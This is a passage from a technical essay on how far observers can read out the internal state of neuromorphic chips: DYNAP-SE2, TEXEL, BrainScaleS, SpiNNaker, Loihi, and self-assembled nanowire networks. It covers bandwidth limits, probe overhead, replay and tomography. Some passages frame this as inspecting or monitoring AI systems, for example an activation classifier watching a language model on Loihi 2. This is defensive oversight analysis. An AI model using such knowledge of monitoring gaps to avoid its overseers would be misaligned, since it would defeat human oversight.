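DYNAP-SE2, from the company SynSense, the University of Zürich and ETH Zürich, runs at biological speed. Its users can watch the membrane potential of only one neuron in each of the chip's four cores, although sampling all 1,024 neurons at 1 kHz and 8 bits would produce only 8.2 Mbit/s, which an ordinary network link could easily carry. Richter, Wu and colleagues (2023) explain in *DYNAP-SE2* that there is no easy way to access thousands of analog values at the same time, whereas spikes can be sent one after another on a shared digital bus.

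| System | Neurons | Speed relative to biology | Data rate for all membrane potentials at 1 kHz biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS-1 wafer | 196,608 | 10,000 | 15.7 Tbit/s |
| BrainScaleS-2 | 512 | 1,000 | 4.1 Gbit/s |
| DYNAP-SE2 | 1,024 | 1 | 8.2 Mbit/s |

In one of the chip's two neuron models, the final rise of a spike can take just a few nanoseconds, too fast for the buffer to the pin to reproduce. An observer loses little, since the chip also reports the spike digitally.

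Slow changes are easier to overlook. DYNAP-SE2 neurons can adjust their own sensitivity to keep their firing rate near a target. This took about 15 minutes in one test by Richter and colleagues, and it can take days with other settings. A neuron's current sensitivity depends on its past activity and exists only as an analog voltage, so no configuration file contains it. The chip's digital settings can't be read back either, but the control software keeps a copy of the settings it sent.

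DYNAP-SE2 neurons also represent their state differently from BrainScaleS neurons. Their transistors operate at such low voltages that the current grows exponentially with the gate voltage:

$$I = I_0\, e^{\kappa V/U_T}.$$

Here $U_T$ is about 25 millivolts at room temperature, and $\kappa$ varies by transistor but is typically around 0.7. The neuron computes with the current, while the voltage on its capacitor varies with the logarithm of that current. Doubling the current raises the voltage by 25 millivolts, so a buffer error of one millivolt becomes an error of nearly 3% in the current. For this reason, Qiao and Indiveri (2019), in *An auto-scaling wide dynamic range current to frequency converter*, prefer to measure the current itself.

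Such neurons tolerate very little loading. Richter and colleagues measured a slowest decay of 108 millivolts per second on a 7.72 pF capacitor, which corresponds to a leak of 0.8 picoamperes (pA). A monitoring circuit that drained another 3 pA would make the voltage fall between four and five times as fast, shortening the neuron's memory from about five seconds to one. An extra leak of this size is realistic, since Richter and colleagues found that one optional circuit in the neuron can add several picoamperes when switched on, even at a setting that should have no effect.

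### Turning a current into pulses

A current mirror avoids this drain. It applies the gate voltage of the neuron's transistor to a second transistor, which then passes nearly the same current from the power supply. The two currents differ slightly because no two transistors are identical, and leakage in the mirror obscures the smallest signals. In the circuit Qiao and Indiveri built, currents below 5.5 pA produced no usable output.

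The converter works much like a neuron. The copied current charges a capacitor until its voltage has changed by a fixed amount $\Delta V$. The circuit then emits a digital pulse, resets the capacitor and starts again. The time between pulses is

$$T = \frac{C\,\Delta V}{I}.$$

With 100 femtofarads and 1 V, a current of 10 pA gives one pulse every 10 milliseconds, and 10 nanoamperes (nA) gives one every 10 microseconds. At 1 microampere, the same circuit would have to produce 10 million pulses per second. To avoid this, it scales larger currents down tenfold and switches to a capacitor ten times as large. It can then measure currents from about 10 pA to 1 µA without exceeding 100,000 pulses per second. At that rate it uses about 36 nanowatts, a tiny fraction of what the BrainScaleS buffer uses.

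Measuring current from the gaps between pulses is slow, especially for small currents, because each gap gives only the average current during that gap. Suppose a current of 10 pA normally produces a pulse every 10 milliseconds. If the current doubles for 2 milliseconds within one gap, that gap shortens to 8 milliseconds. The observer would calculate a steady current of 12.5 pA and miss the surge.

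Larger currents produce shorter gaps, which are harder to time precisely. If the receiver's clock has a resolution of one microsecond, a 10-microsecond gap is uncertain by about 10%. Timing 100 gaps together reduces the uncertainty to 0.1%, but the measurement then takes a millisecond and averages out any faster change.

DYNAP-SE2 has 64 converters of this general type. TEXEL, a chip designed mainly at the University of Groningen, has 24. Greatorex, Richter and colleagues (2024), in *TEXEL*, report that its users can choose among 49,682 currents, far more than its 180 neurons might suggest. The list of signals explains the number. There are five currents in each of the 9,720 synapses that can learn, six in each neuron, and one calibration current in each of the two cores:

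$$5 \times 9{,}720 + 6 \times 180 + 2 = 49{,}682.$$

That makes 12 kinds of current, so the 24 converters are probably one for each kind in each core. If so, an observer could watch a synapse's record of recent input alongside its neuron's record of recent firing, but couldn't watch the same signal in two synapses of one core at once. To cover all 4,860 learning synapses in a core, the observer would have to select them one at a time.

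The method works well for a single synapse. Greatorex and colleagues followed one as it learned, and the pulses captured signals that changed over about 10 milliseconds, 100 milliseconds and one second. They also found that the converters in the two cores produced different pulse rates for the same current, so anyone comparing the cores has to calibrate each converter first, using the calibration currents.

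TEXEL's designers also plan to add memristors to the chip. The network would read a synapse's memristors at every incoming spike, and two of the synapse's five currents would show how they respond. Observing these currents would add no reads and therefore no read disturb. The measurement would be coarse, however. A read lasts 500 microseconds in the designers' simulations, and with the converter values from the example above, a current of 1 nA would produce only five pulses in that time.

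### Combining many runs

If a network behaved identically every time, a few channels would be enough to record every neuron. An observer could record 12 neurons on the BrainScaleS-1 wafer, repeat the experiment with the next 12, and combine the recordings after 16,384 runs. With one biological second per run, the wafer would need 1.6 seconds of running time. The whole series would take about 27 minutes if each run took 100 milliseconds to prepare, roughly the time Müller and colleagues give for a complete reconfiguration of BrainScaleS-2. On DYNAP-SE2, 256 runs would record every membrane potential.

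This would work on purely digital neuromorphic chips, which Müller, Schmitt and colleagues (2020) describe as deterministic in *The Operating System of the Neuromorphic BrainScaleS-1 System*. Analog circuits never repeat a run exactly. When Kaiser and colleagues ran one neuron several times with the same settings and input current, the voltage traces matched closely at first, but the spike times diverged as the runs went on.

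Thermal noise alone would cause some of this. It makes the voltage on a capacitor fluctuate by

$$\sigma_V = \sqrt{\frac{kT}{C}} = \sqrt{\frac{4.1 \times 10^{-21}\ \text{J}}{2.36 \times 10^{-12}\ \text{F}}} \approx 42\ \text{µV}.$$

That is tiny compared with a threshold of around a volt, but it matters when the voltage approaches the threshold slowly. If the voltage rises by 100 µV per microsecond, the noise shifts the spike by about 0.4 microseconds. Each spike sets the starting time for the next, so the shifts accumulate. If they are independent, the typical error after 25 spikes is five times as large, about 2 microseconds, or 2 milliseconds of biological time. Other noise in the circuits adds to this. In a network, a late spike may fail to push another neuron over its threshold, after which the two runs differ in which neurons fire.

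BrainScaleS-1 also varies because it stores its neuron settings as charge on insulated transistor gates, and the stored values come out slightly different each time the chip writes them. An observer who combines runs should therefore change only which neurons are selected, without rewriting the other settings.

Repeated runs still give good averages. *Accelerated physical emulation of Bayesian inference in spiking neural networks* (2018) shows the responses of 100 BrainScaleS-1 neurons, each averaged over 375 incoming spikes and then smoothed to remove readout noise. Averaging 375 responses reduces independent noise by a factor of about 19.

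Averages don't show which events happened together. Suppose neurons A and B each come close to their thresholds in half of all runs. If the observer records them in separate runs, the recordings would look the same whether the two neurons always do this together or never do. A network that combines the two signals could behave very differently in these two cases.

Spikes can supply some of the missing information, because BrainScaleS-2 can send out the spikes of all its neurons during every run. An observer could compare only runs in which the spikes agree, or feed the recorded spikes into a software model that calculates the membrane potentials. To test how closely such a model matches the hardware, Aamir and colleagues sent the same 640 input spikes to a neuron on the prototype and to a simulated one. The spike times were similar, but even after correction for a constant offset, the voltages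 typically differed by 45 millivolts, about a sixth of the 270 millivolts between rest and threshold. They had tuned the neuron by hand, and a full calibration might reduce the error. Without one, the model could show a neuron safely below its threshold when the real neuron was about to fire.

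## Loihi and SpiNNaker: digital spiking chips that can be read exactly but not quickly

On Intel's Loihi chips and the University of Manchester's SpiNNaker machines, a neuron's membrane potential is a binary number in memory. Reading it returns the exact value without changing it. An observer needs no ADC and doesn't drain charge from the neuron the way a direct connection would on BrainScaleS. The remaining difficulty is moving the numbers off the chip, so these systems show how much bandwidth alone limits an observer.

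Both designs divide a network among many small cores and advance it in time steps, each typically representing one millisecond. In each step, every core updates its neurons' potentials and sends out any spikes.

### Recordings that wait in memory

A SpiNNaker chip has up to 18 small ARM processors that share 128 megabytes of memory. A full board carries 48 chips, but only one of them has a working Ethernet connection, so all data recorded on the other 47 has to pass through that chip.

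*SpiNNTools* (Rowley, Brenninkmeijer and colleagues, 2018) describes how the software handles this. Before a run, it divides each chip's free memory among the cores and calculates how many time steps each core can record before its share is full. The whole machine then runs for the smallest of these step counts and stops. The host computer copies out the recordings, clears the memory and resumes the network.

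Copying was slow at first because the host requested at most 256 bytes at a time and waited for each reply, and data from chips without Ethernet crossed the board in packets that carried only 24 bits each. The speed was about 8 Mbit/s from the Ethernet chip and 2 Mbit/s from the others. After a redesign, one request started a stream of 64-bit packets, and the host asked again only for missing pieces. This raised the speed to as much as 40 Mbit/s from any chip. The host's Python program then had trouble keeping up, so the developers rewrote the receiving part in C++ and Java.

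Suppose that each chip simulates 1,600 neurons and records every membrane potential as a 32-bit number once per millisecond. Each chip would produce 51 Mbit/s, enough to fill its memory in 21 seconds even if all of it were free at the start. The 48 chips would then hold 51.5 gigabits, which would take 21 minutes to copy at 40 Mbit/s. The observer would wait about a minute for every second of recorded activity. At the original speeds, the same copy would have taken seven hours. Using more boards adds Ethernet links, but it doesn't shorten the wait if each added board simulates as many neurons.

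The software can also try to empty the memory while the network runs. Rowley and colleagues report that the Ethernet link is generally too slow for this and that data tends to get lost. In the example, the board would need a 2.5 Gbit/s link.

Spikes are easier to follow live because the cores already send them to each other as packets. The user can add an extra recipient, a program on one core that bundles the packets and forwards them to the host. This adds traffic, and a SpiNNaker router drops a packet when it stays blocked for too long. Software can retrieve the dropped packet and resend it, but the hardware has room for only one, so if the router drops a second packet before the software has collected the first, the second is lost. The software counts and reports these losses because they may make the simulation's results wrong. Heavy live recording could therefore change what a SpiNNaker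 network computes, even though reading its memory changes nothing.

### 270 spikes per millisecond

SpiNNaker 2 has 152 cores on each chip. In *Dynamic neural manifolds for flexible closed-loop control on neuromorphic hardware*, von Seeler, Tetzlaff and Lehr (2026) used 16 cores to run a ring of 500 neurons that steers a simulated robot through a maze. Each neuron has an internal activity level $r$ between 0 and 1, which determines how often it spikes.

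Recording these levels soon fills the local memory. A core holds 32 neurons and has 128 kilobytes of memory. At 4 bytes per value, one second of recording, or 1,000 steps, would take 32 × 4 × 1,000 = 128,000 bytes, leaving no room for the network.

The researchers therefore streamed the spikes to the host during the run. They received up to about 270 spikes per one-millisecond step and expect better buffering to raise this number. That was enough for their network, which produces at most 250 spikes per step because each neuron can spike at most every second step. Filling all 152 cores with the same kind of neuron would give 4,864 neurons and up to 2,432 spikes per step, about nine times what the stream carried.

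Even a complete record of the spikes doesn't reveal the activity levels. In this design, neuron $i$ spikes at step $t$ whenever $t + i$ is a multiple of

$$\left\lceil \frac{2}{r} \right\rceil,$$

which is $2/r$ rounded up to a whole number. A level of 0.70 gives 2.86 and a level of 0.95 gives 2.11. Both round up to 3, so both neurons spike every third step. An observer who needs to tell these levels apart has to read the memory.

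### Probes on Loihi

Intel's software for Loihi includes a recording tool, called a probe, that copies a chosen variable off the chip at each time step. According to *Event-based attention and tracking on neuromorphic hardware* (Renner, Evanusa and Sandamirskaya, 2019), probes can record a neuron's spikes, membrane voltage and input current, and a synapse's weight and traces. The traces are running records of recent spikes on either side of the synapse, which the chip uses for learning. In principle, an inspector can therefore read nearly everything they might ask for as an exact number.

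Probing affects the chip's performance, and it didn't scale to the network that Renner and colleagues built. Their network followed a moving object in the output of an event-based camera, which reports changes in brightness pixel by pixel. It had two main layers of 64 × 64 neurons and ran for 6,500 steps. They couldn't probe a network of that size for so long, so they plotted the tracked object's path from a simulation of the same equations in ordinary software. At one bit per neuron per step, all the spikes of both layers would fit in 7 megabytes, which any computer could have stored, so the bottleneck was evidently in collecting the data on the chip.

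Probes also take up room that the network could use. Angelidis, Buchholz and colleagues (2021), in *A Spiking Central Pattern Generator for the Control of a Simulated Lamprey*, ran a network that produces the swimming movements of an eel-like robot. A Loihi board could hold about 30,000 neurons without probes but only about 22,000 with them, roughly a quarter fewer. Those probes recorded only the combined output of each group of neurons, which is far less than the state of every neuron.

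Loihi 2 has more neurons and a faster interface than the original Loihi, but its readout is still limited. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, ran a model of the whole fruit fly brain, about 140,000 neurons, on 12 chips. Each chip held about 11,500 neurons but had only 992 spike counters, enough to monitor fewer than 9% of them. Reading the counters also slowed the run significantly. A way to stream spikes directly over Ethernet existed but was not yet generally available.

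For some experiments, 992 counters are plenty. In Wang and colleagues' test, random input drove about 20 sugar-sensing neurons, and the resulting activity stayed within a few hundred neurons. Software simulations had already shown which ones, so an experimenter would know where to put the counters. An inspector looking for unexpected activity wouldn't know where to put them and would have to cover every neuron. That would take 12 runs with the same random input, each with the counters on different neurons. The results could be combined because a digital chip can repeat a computation exactly.

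Recording spikes on Loihi 2 also changes the program it runs. Rosen, Gaurav and Yi (2026), in *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*, simulated the 302 neurons of a roundworm on a single chip. They could probe the neurons' voltages directly, but to record spikes they had to add connections from the chosen neurons to separate receivers and probe the receivers at every step. This adds little overhead for 302 neurons on a chip with room for nearly a million, but recording a full chip this way would require a receiver for each neuron, and the receivers need space too.

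### How much slower?

Descriptions of the slowdown are easier to find than measurements. In *Solving a steady-state PDE using spiking networks and neuromorphic hardware*, Smith, Severa and colleagues (2020) write that continuous readout slows the first Loihi "dramatically", but they don't give a factor. They did measure the slowdown on TrueNorth, an older digital spiking chip from IBM.

The researchers could get only the total time for loading, running and exporting from TrueNorth, so they timed three versions of the same job. The first ran for a single step, which gave the loading time. The second ran all 7 million steps with spike output switched off, and the third ran them with it on. Subtracting the first time from the second gave 3,386 seconds for the computation. Subtracting the second from the third gave 834 seconds for exporting 11.25 billion spikes, so reading out the spikes made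 the run 25% longer.

That figure looks mild partly because the chip was slow. Each step took 484 microseconds, while exporting the roughly 1,600 spikes it produced took 119. Renner and colleagues measured steps of about 20 microseconds on Loihi, without probes. If a network at that speed produced as many spikes and exported them no faster, each step would take 139 microseconds, and the run would take about seven times as long.

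A performance model by Timcheck, Pierro and Shrestha (2026), in *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2*, helps explain when extra traffic matters. Cores on Loihi 2 wait for one another at the end of each time step, so the slowest part of the chip sets the pace. In simplified form, a step takes at least

$$T = \max\left(T_{\text{compute}},\; \frac{N}{B},\; T_{\text{sync}}\right).$$

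Here $T_{\text{compute}}$ is the time the busiest core needs, $N$ is the number of bits on the busiest link between cores, $B$ is that link's bandwidth, and $T_{\text{sync}}$ is the minimum time for the cores to synchronise. Suppose the busiest core needs 15 microseconds and the busiest link needs 10. If recording adds 40% to the link's traffic, the link needs 14 microseconds, which is still less than the core needs, so the network does not slow down. If recording doubles the traffic, the link needs 20 microseconds and the whole network takes a third longer to run.

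The model was made for ordinary network traffic, and a probe may also use other resources, such as time on the chip's conventional processors. But the model suggests that an observer can sometimes fit the recording into spare capacity by choosing what to record and where to place the neurons. Timcheck and colleagues found that placement alone can change the speed considerably.

### Counting on the chip and reading once

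Smith and colleagues calculated the temperature along a heated wire by following random walkers, imaginary particles that step left or right at random. The answer depends only on how often walkers visit each position, not on when, so they had the chip count the visits instead of reading it out continuously.

The researchers stored the visit counts in neurons without a leak, whose voltage doesn't decay between spikes. If every visit adds the same amount to a neuron's voltage, the final voltage gives the number of visits. The chip ran 7.5 million steps in 42 seconds on average, and the researchers read these neurons only at the end.

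The researchers' simulations used 40 positions along the wire. At 24 bits per count, the final readout is 960 bits, while sending all 40 counts at every step would have produced 7.2 gigabits.

As with averages computed on BrainScaleS-2, the observer has to decide in advance what to keep, and a total doesn't show when events occurred. One compromise is to read the counters at intervals. Reading every 1,000 steps instead of every step cuts the data a thousandfold and still places each event within a 1,000-step window.

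Each Loihi 2 core has some built-in counters of this kind, which count its neuron updates, reads of synaptic memory and synaptic operations (multiplications of incoming spikes by weights). Timcheck and colleagues read these counters after a run to measure how much work each core had done. A core can hold up to 8,192 neurons, so the counts can show that one region of a network was unusually busy, but not which neurons were responsible.

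### The data rate of a billion neurons

The largest Loihi 2 system has 1,152 chips and 1.15 billion neurons. If its neurons spike 10 times per second on average (an assumed rate) and each spike leaves as a 32-bit address, the spikes alone amount to

$$1.15 \times 10^9 \times 10\ \text{per second} \times 32\ \text{bits} \approx 0.37\ \text{Tbit/s}.$$

Sending every membrane potential once per millisecond, at 24 bits each, would take

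$$1.15 \times 10^9 \times 1{,}000\ \text{per second} \times 24\ \text{bits} \approx 28\ \text{Tbit/s}.$$

Reading the potentials takes 75 times the bandwidth of reading the spikes, because a silent neuron sends no spikes but still has a potential. Both bandwidths assume steps of one millisecond. If the system ran a step every 20 microseconds, both would be 50 times higher.

*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Loihi 2 can exchange up to 160 million 32-bit messages per second with the outside, or 5.1 Gbit/s. Each chip holds about a million of the billion neurons. Sending their spikes would use 6% of a link of that speed, while sending the neurons' potentials would require nearly five times its capacity. For the whole system, the spikes would fill 72 links and the potentials about 5,400.

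| What the observer records | Rate for the whole system | Links needed at 5.1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| All spikes, at 10 per neuron per second | 0.37 Tbit/s | 72 |
| All membrane potentials, at 1 kHz | 28 Tbit/s | 5,400 |

Weights are much less of a problem, as long as they stay fixed. The system has up to 128 billion synapses. Making an exact copy of all their weights, at 8 bits each, takes 200 seconds over one link.

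Recordings of smaller networks can also fit within the link's capacity. Abreu and colleagues ran a language model with 370 million parameters on 24 Loihi 2 chips, one for each of its blocks. If each block passes on 1,024 values, recording all the blocks' outputs takes 24,576 messages per token (a word or part of one). The model generates 41.5 tokens per second, so recording takes about a million messages per second, less than 1% of the link's capacity. When the model reads a prompt, it processes 6,632 tokens per second, and the same recording would take 163 million messages per second, just over the limit. An activation classifier outside the chips could therefore monitor every block's output for each token the model generates, if the chips can collect the values fast enough.

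### When a slower network behaves differently

Slowing a Loihi network doesn't change its result if the network has no interaction with the outside world. Because the cores wait for one another at every step, each spike still arrives in the same step, though later in real time. The walkers on the heated wire would take the same paths, and the final temperatures would be identical.

This no longer holds when the input is live. In one of Renner and colleagues' tests, each time step covered one millisecond of camera events, and the neurons' voltages decayed with a time constant of 20 steps, or 20 milliseconds. If probes stretched each step to two milliseconds while the camera kept running, the time constant would become 40 milliseconds, so the network would retain old positions for twice as long. The object would also move twice as far between steps. Because the network keeps its focus by favouring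 input close to the object's last position, it might lose a fast object that it would otherwise have followed, and the exact recording would then show a failure caused by the probes.

Probes don't make a chip miss deadlines until they use up its spare time. A chip that needs 20 microseconds per step and has a millisecond available can slow down 50-fold without missing a deadline. Communication with the host also uses this spare time. In the swimming robot experiment, Loihi needed about one second to compute 10 seconds of swimming, but setting up the network and exchanging data with the host took most of the total time. SpiNNaker needed about two seconds for the same computation, but stayed close to real time overall because its software was already optimised for that.

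On SpiNNaker 2, the robot's commands depend on the spike stream. A spike produced at step 0 passes through a spike-collecting core at step 1 and reaches the host at step 2. The host's response can reach the neurons at step 3. If an observer requested enough extra data to fill the same connection, the commands could arrive late.

Both experiments used simulated robots, and a simulator can wait for a slow chip, but a physical robot can't pause while SpiNNaker empties its memory. An inspector could instead record only the inputs and the step in which each one arrived, then replay them later on a second chip, as slowly as necessary, with all the probes switched on. If the inspector also restores the initial state and any random numbers, a digital chip will produce the same spikes again, including those that led to a mistake.

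A replay in software would avoid the limit on probes, but it could be very slow. Rosen and colleagues found that Loihi 2 ran their worm models 514 to 1,211 times faster than NEURON, a standard simulator. If an exact software copy of the chip were 500 times slower than the chip, replaying one hour would take about three weeks. Either kind of replay can explain a harmful action afterwards, but a monitor that must prevent it can use only the data that leaves the chip in time.

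## Nanowire networks: inferring the inside from electrodes at the edge

A self-assembled nanowire network can contain about a hundred million memristors per square centimetre, but an observer can measure them only through the few electrodes placed on the network. The memristors have no addresses, so the observer can't request a particular value and wait for it to arrive, as on Loihi and SpiNNaker, where every neuron has an address.

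### A mat of silver wires

Making such a network takes little more than drying a drop of liquid that contains nanowires. In *Self-organizing memristive nanowire networks with structural plasticity emulate biological neuronal circuits*, Milano, Pedretti and colleagues (2019) used alcohol containing silver wires 115 nanometres thick and 20 to 50 micrometres long. When the alcohol evaporated, the wires lay across one another at random, with about a million crossings per square millimetre.

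A polymer coating one or two nanometres thick separates the wires where they cross, which makes each crossing a memristor. A voltage dissolves silver from one wire into ions, which drift through the polymer and turn back into metal, forming a filament that joins the wires. Without a voltage, the filament tends to dissolve. In *Self-Organising Memristive Networks as Physical Learning Systems*, Caravelli, Milano and colleagues (2025) report that a single junction's memory lasts milliseconds to seconds. A large current can also break a wire, which permanently changes the wiring, and the gap then behaves as a new memristor.

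In a crossbar, every device sits where a known row meets a known column, and both wires lead to the edge. That is why regression could recover the weights on HERMES. In a nanowire mat, a wire touches many others and usually ends inside the mat. To select one junction, an observer would have to contact both of its wires separately, but an electrode usually touches a cluster of wires.

Suppose the only route between two electrodes passes through two junctions in series, each of 2 µS. The conductance of the route is 2 × 2 / (2 + 2) = 1 µS. Junctions of 1.5 and 3 µS also give 1.5 × 3 / (1.5 + 3) = 1 µS. The observer can't reach the wire between the junctions, so can't tell the two pairs apart at any small voltage.

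Two routes that measure the same at the electrodes can still respond differently to the next input. With 0.3 V across each route, a pair of equal junctions gets 0.15 V each, while an unequal pair gets 0.2 and 0.1 V. If junctions start to strengthen at 0.18 V (an illustrative threshold), only the unequal pair changes. Milano, Pilati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Memristance and transmemristance in multiterminal memristive systems* that measurements at the electrodes reflect the internal state but don't describe it completely.

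### A map from 208 readings

Electrical resistance tomography estimates the conductance inside a sheet from measurements at its edge. In *Tomography of memory engrams in self-organizing nanowire connectomes* (2023), Milano, Cultrera and colleagues applied it to networks one centimetre square, with 16 needle electrodes around the edge.

The instrument first applies a small voltage between electrodes 1 and 2 and measures the current. This current also produces voltages elsewhere in the sheet. The instrument measures them between electrodes 3 and 4, then 4 and 5, and so on around the edge, for 13 pairs in all. It then drives electrodes 2 and 3 and repeats the round. After 16 rounds it has 16 × 13 = 208 readings of the form

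$$R_{ij,kl} = \frac{V_{kl}}{I_{ij}},$$

where $i$ and $j$ are the driven electrodes and $k$ and $l$ the measured ones. It skips pairs that share an electrode with the driven pair, because those readings would include the unknown resistance of the contact.

Software then starts with an estimated conductance map, calculates the readings it would produce, and adjusts the map until those readings match the measured ones. In the 2023 experiment, a scan took about 40 seconds and the map resolved details about 2 millimetres across. A patch that size contains roughly four million junctions.

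The researchers stimulated an even network with 3 V for 10 seconds between two electrodes on nearly opposite sides. The next map showed that a region of raised conductance linked the two electrodes, and this region faded over the following scans. In an uneven network, the raised region was larger around one electrode, where the wires already conducted better. A 1 V pulse left a trace that faded, but a 2 V pulse left one that hardly faded. Milano and colleagues attribute such lasting traces to stable filaments, changes in the wiring, or both. The maps can't distinguish these causes because each appears as raised conductance.

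In *Mapping and Tracking Conductivity in Memristive Nanowire Networks With Electrical Resistance Tomography* (Cultrera, Milano and colleagues, 2026), the same group tracked a network's conductance for an hour after stimulating it. A five-second 1.5 V pulse raised the conductance between the two stimulated electrodes by 31%. After about an hour it had returned to its starting value, but the map still showed a small patch of raised conductance in one corner. Someone measuring only between those two electrodes would have concluded that the network had fully recovered.

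The first map after the pulse showed a rise of only about 1% along the channel. This is not directly comparable with the 31%, which includes the contacts and was measured earlier. Tomography also spreads out narrow features. If conductance rose by 20% in a strip 0.1 millimetres wide, a map with a resolution of 2 millimetres could show a 1% rise across 2 millimetres.

### 120 numbers for 6,877 junctions

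The electrodes limit the observer well before the data link does, because they can supply only a fixed number of independent values. Each reading in the 2026 study had a random error of about 0.1%, which corresponds to about 10 useful bits. A scan of 208 readings in 50 seconds therefore produces about 42 bits per second, which the data link can easily carry.

For small voltages, the network is a web of ordinary resistors. Let the matrix $L$ contain the conductances of all connections between wires, and divide the wires into those with electrodes ($e$) and hidden ones ($h$). No current enters or leaves the hidden wires from outside, so they drop out of the equations. The currents at the electrodes depend only on the voltages there and on the smaller matrix

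$$M = L_{ee} - L_{eh}\,L_{hh}^{-1}\,L_{he}.$$

For two junctions $a$ and $b$ in series, this leaves the single value $ab/(a+b)$, as in the example. With $n$ electrodes, $M$ has $n$ rows and $n$ columns. It is symmetric, and each of its rows adds up to zero, because equal voltages everywhere drive no current. That leaves at most

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

independent values, or 120 for 16 electrodes. Taking 208 readings doesn't get around the limit. Exchanging the driven and measured pairs gives the same value, so only 104 of the readings are independent. The other 16 values would require the readings that the instrument skips.

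Baccetti, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Ergodicity, lack thereof, and the performance of reservoir computing with memristive networks*, simulated a network of 1,000 wires with 6,877 junctions. Sixteen electrodes would give one number for every 57 junctions. Getting as many numbers as junctions would take at least 118 electrodes, or about 14,000 for the hundred million junctions in a real sample. Even then, some junctions might remain indistinguishable, like the two in series. An electrode on every wire would distinguish them, because $M$ would then contain each junction's conductance directly.

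The reconstruction software divides the sheet into 9,554 elements, so countless maps fit the 104 independent readings equally well. To choose among them, it minimises

$$\lVert R_{\text{calc}}(\sigma) - R \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert D\sigma \rVert^2.$$

The first term measures how badly the map $\sigma$ fits the readings. The second term steers the software toward smooth maps, because $D\sigma$ is large where conductance changes abruptly from one element to the next. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of this effect.

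Cultrera and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by scanning an unchanged network twice and mapping the difference between the scans, which should be blank. The map showed false features at 0.005 and was practically blank at 0.135. A larger $\lambda$, which makes the map smoother, would also pass this test but hide real features, so they checked that the stimulated channels remained visible.

The method also treats a tangle of wires as a continuous sheet. Simulations in *Electrical conductivity of conductive films based on random metallic nanowire networks* (2025) support this for dense networks, in which the resistance between two points grew with the logarithm of the distance between them, as it does in a uniform sheet. The approximation is reasonable for averages over millimetres, but it does not describe individual junctions.

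Sampling a fixed state faster doesn't reveal more of the network's interior, because every scan measures the same 104 independent values. Averaging a thousand scans would give a more precise value for the combined conductance of the two junctions in series, 1 µS, but not the conductance of each. Measuring the network's response to a stronger voltage can provide new information, because an equal pair of junctions then behaves differently from an unequal pair. But interpreting the response requires a model of how junctions change, and the stronger voltage alters the state the observer wanted to read.

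Adding electrodes provides more information about the network, but reading them takes longer. The 2019 device had 60 metal pads around a 7-millimetre square, enough for 1,770 independent values. The same scanning scheme would need 60 × 57 = 3,420 readings, which would take about 14 minutes if each took a quarter of a second, as in the 2026 tomography setup. The network in the 2026 paper by Milano and colleagues has a grid of electrodes across its surface, so its middle can be measured too. However, a metal pad connects all the wires it touches, so adding pads to an existing network changes the circuit. Cultrera's group kept its electrodes at the edge partly because this is less invasive.

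In *Emerging Spatiotemporal Dynamics in Multiterminal Neuromorphic Nanowire Networks*, Pilati, Michieletti and colleagues (2024) work with voltage maps and conductances between electrodes. Such measurements need no smoothness assumption unless one interpolates between electrodes.

Images can provide some of the information that the electrodes don't. *Nanowire networks' interconnection graphs from their photomicrographs* (2026) is about extracting the wiring from microscope images. Knowing the wiring would remove one large unknown, but the conductance of each junction would still have to be inferred, and wires that appear to touch may not be connected electrically. Thermal imaging shows where the network dissipates most of its power, which is only indirect evidence of the main current paths. It also needs enough current to warm the wires, which may be more than a gentle scan would use.

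### Whether the scan changes the network

Tomography normally drives a fixed current through each pair of electrodes. Cultrera, Milano and colleagues (2021) showed in *Recommended implementation of electrical resistance tomography for conductivity mapping* that this can alter a nanowire network. When the path between two electrodes conducts poorly, the instrument must raise the voltage to maintain the current. At 400 µA the voltage reached 331 millivolts, and parts of the conductivity map changed by up to 20%.

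The researchers next fixed the voltage at 100 millivolts instead. The scan delivered nearly the same energy and up to 780 µA, but the map stayed within 1.3% of one made at 5 millivolts. Voltage therefore seems to cause the damage, which fits the way filaments form. In the fixed-current scans, changes began when the voltage reached about 240 millivolts. The 2023 experiment used fixed voltage for this reason, and the 2026 study used only 10 millivolts.

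The readings contain a check of their own. If the network stays the same throughout a scan, exchanging the driven and measured pairs must not change the result. Arranging the readings in a matrix $Z$, the 2021 study measures any violation as

$$\nu = \frac{\lVert Z - Z^{T} \rVert}{\lVert Z + Z^{T} \rVert},$$

where $Z^T$ is the matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. The index stayed near zero in the fixed-voltage scans and rose in the fixed-current scans that altered the network. In the 2026 study, exchanged readings differed by less than 0.6% before stimulation and 0.9% afterwards, about as much as repeated readings of the same kind.

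This is good evidence that the network as a whole stayed stable, but it doesn't rule out every disturbance. If the first reading strengthened a junction and it stayed that way, later readings would still match one another. A change in one junction among a hundred million would be too small to detect above the noise. Cultrera and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence against local electric fields strong enough to alter connections.

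Another difficulty is that the scan may send current along different paths from the computation. On HERMES, reading a weight applies the same voltage to the same device as computing does, so an inspector can express a scan as an equivalent number of ordinary operations. In a nanowire network, the computation might send signals between opposite sides, while the scan drives neighbouring electrodes and concentrates current near the edge, where some junctions may never have carried much current before.

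Stronger currents change the paths being measured. Manning, Niosi and colleagues (2018), in *Emergence of Winner-takes-all Connectivity Paths in Random Nanowire Networks*, found that the conductance of silver networks rose in steps as they increased the current. In their simulations, a weak current spread over many routes. As the current increased, a single route took over, and further routes then opened one at a time. The first step in the experiment was at about 10 µS, an eighth of the conductance quantum (77.5 µS, the conductance of a single electron channel). This matches a path of eight junctions with one channel each. An electrode measurement can thus reveal how many junctions a path contains, but only by using enough current to create the path.

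Junctions may also relax during the scan. If a filament fades with a time constant of five seconds, it loses 63% of its added conductance before the second of the 16 rounds ends, so the final map combines readings from different states. This hardly affected the traces that Cultrera's group followed, which lasted much longer than a scan. Faster instruments would help with short-lived traces, and according to the 2021 study, dedicated tomography hardware can refresh a map within milliseconds.

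An experimenter can separate read disturb from drift in ordinary memristors by leaving a matching group of devices unread. A nanowire network has no exact match. Two samples from one batch may have similar average conductances, but their wires are arranged differently, and nobody can program the junctions of one to copy the other.

### One variable for the whole network

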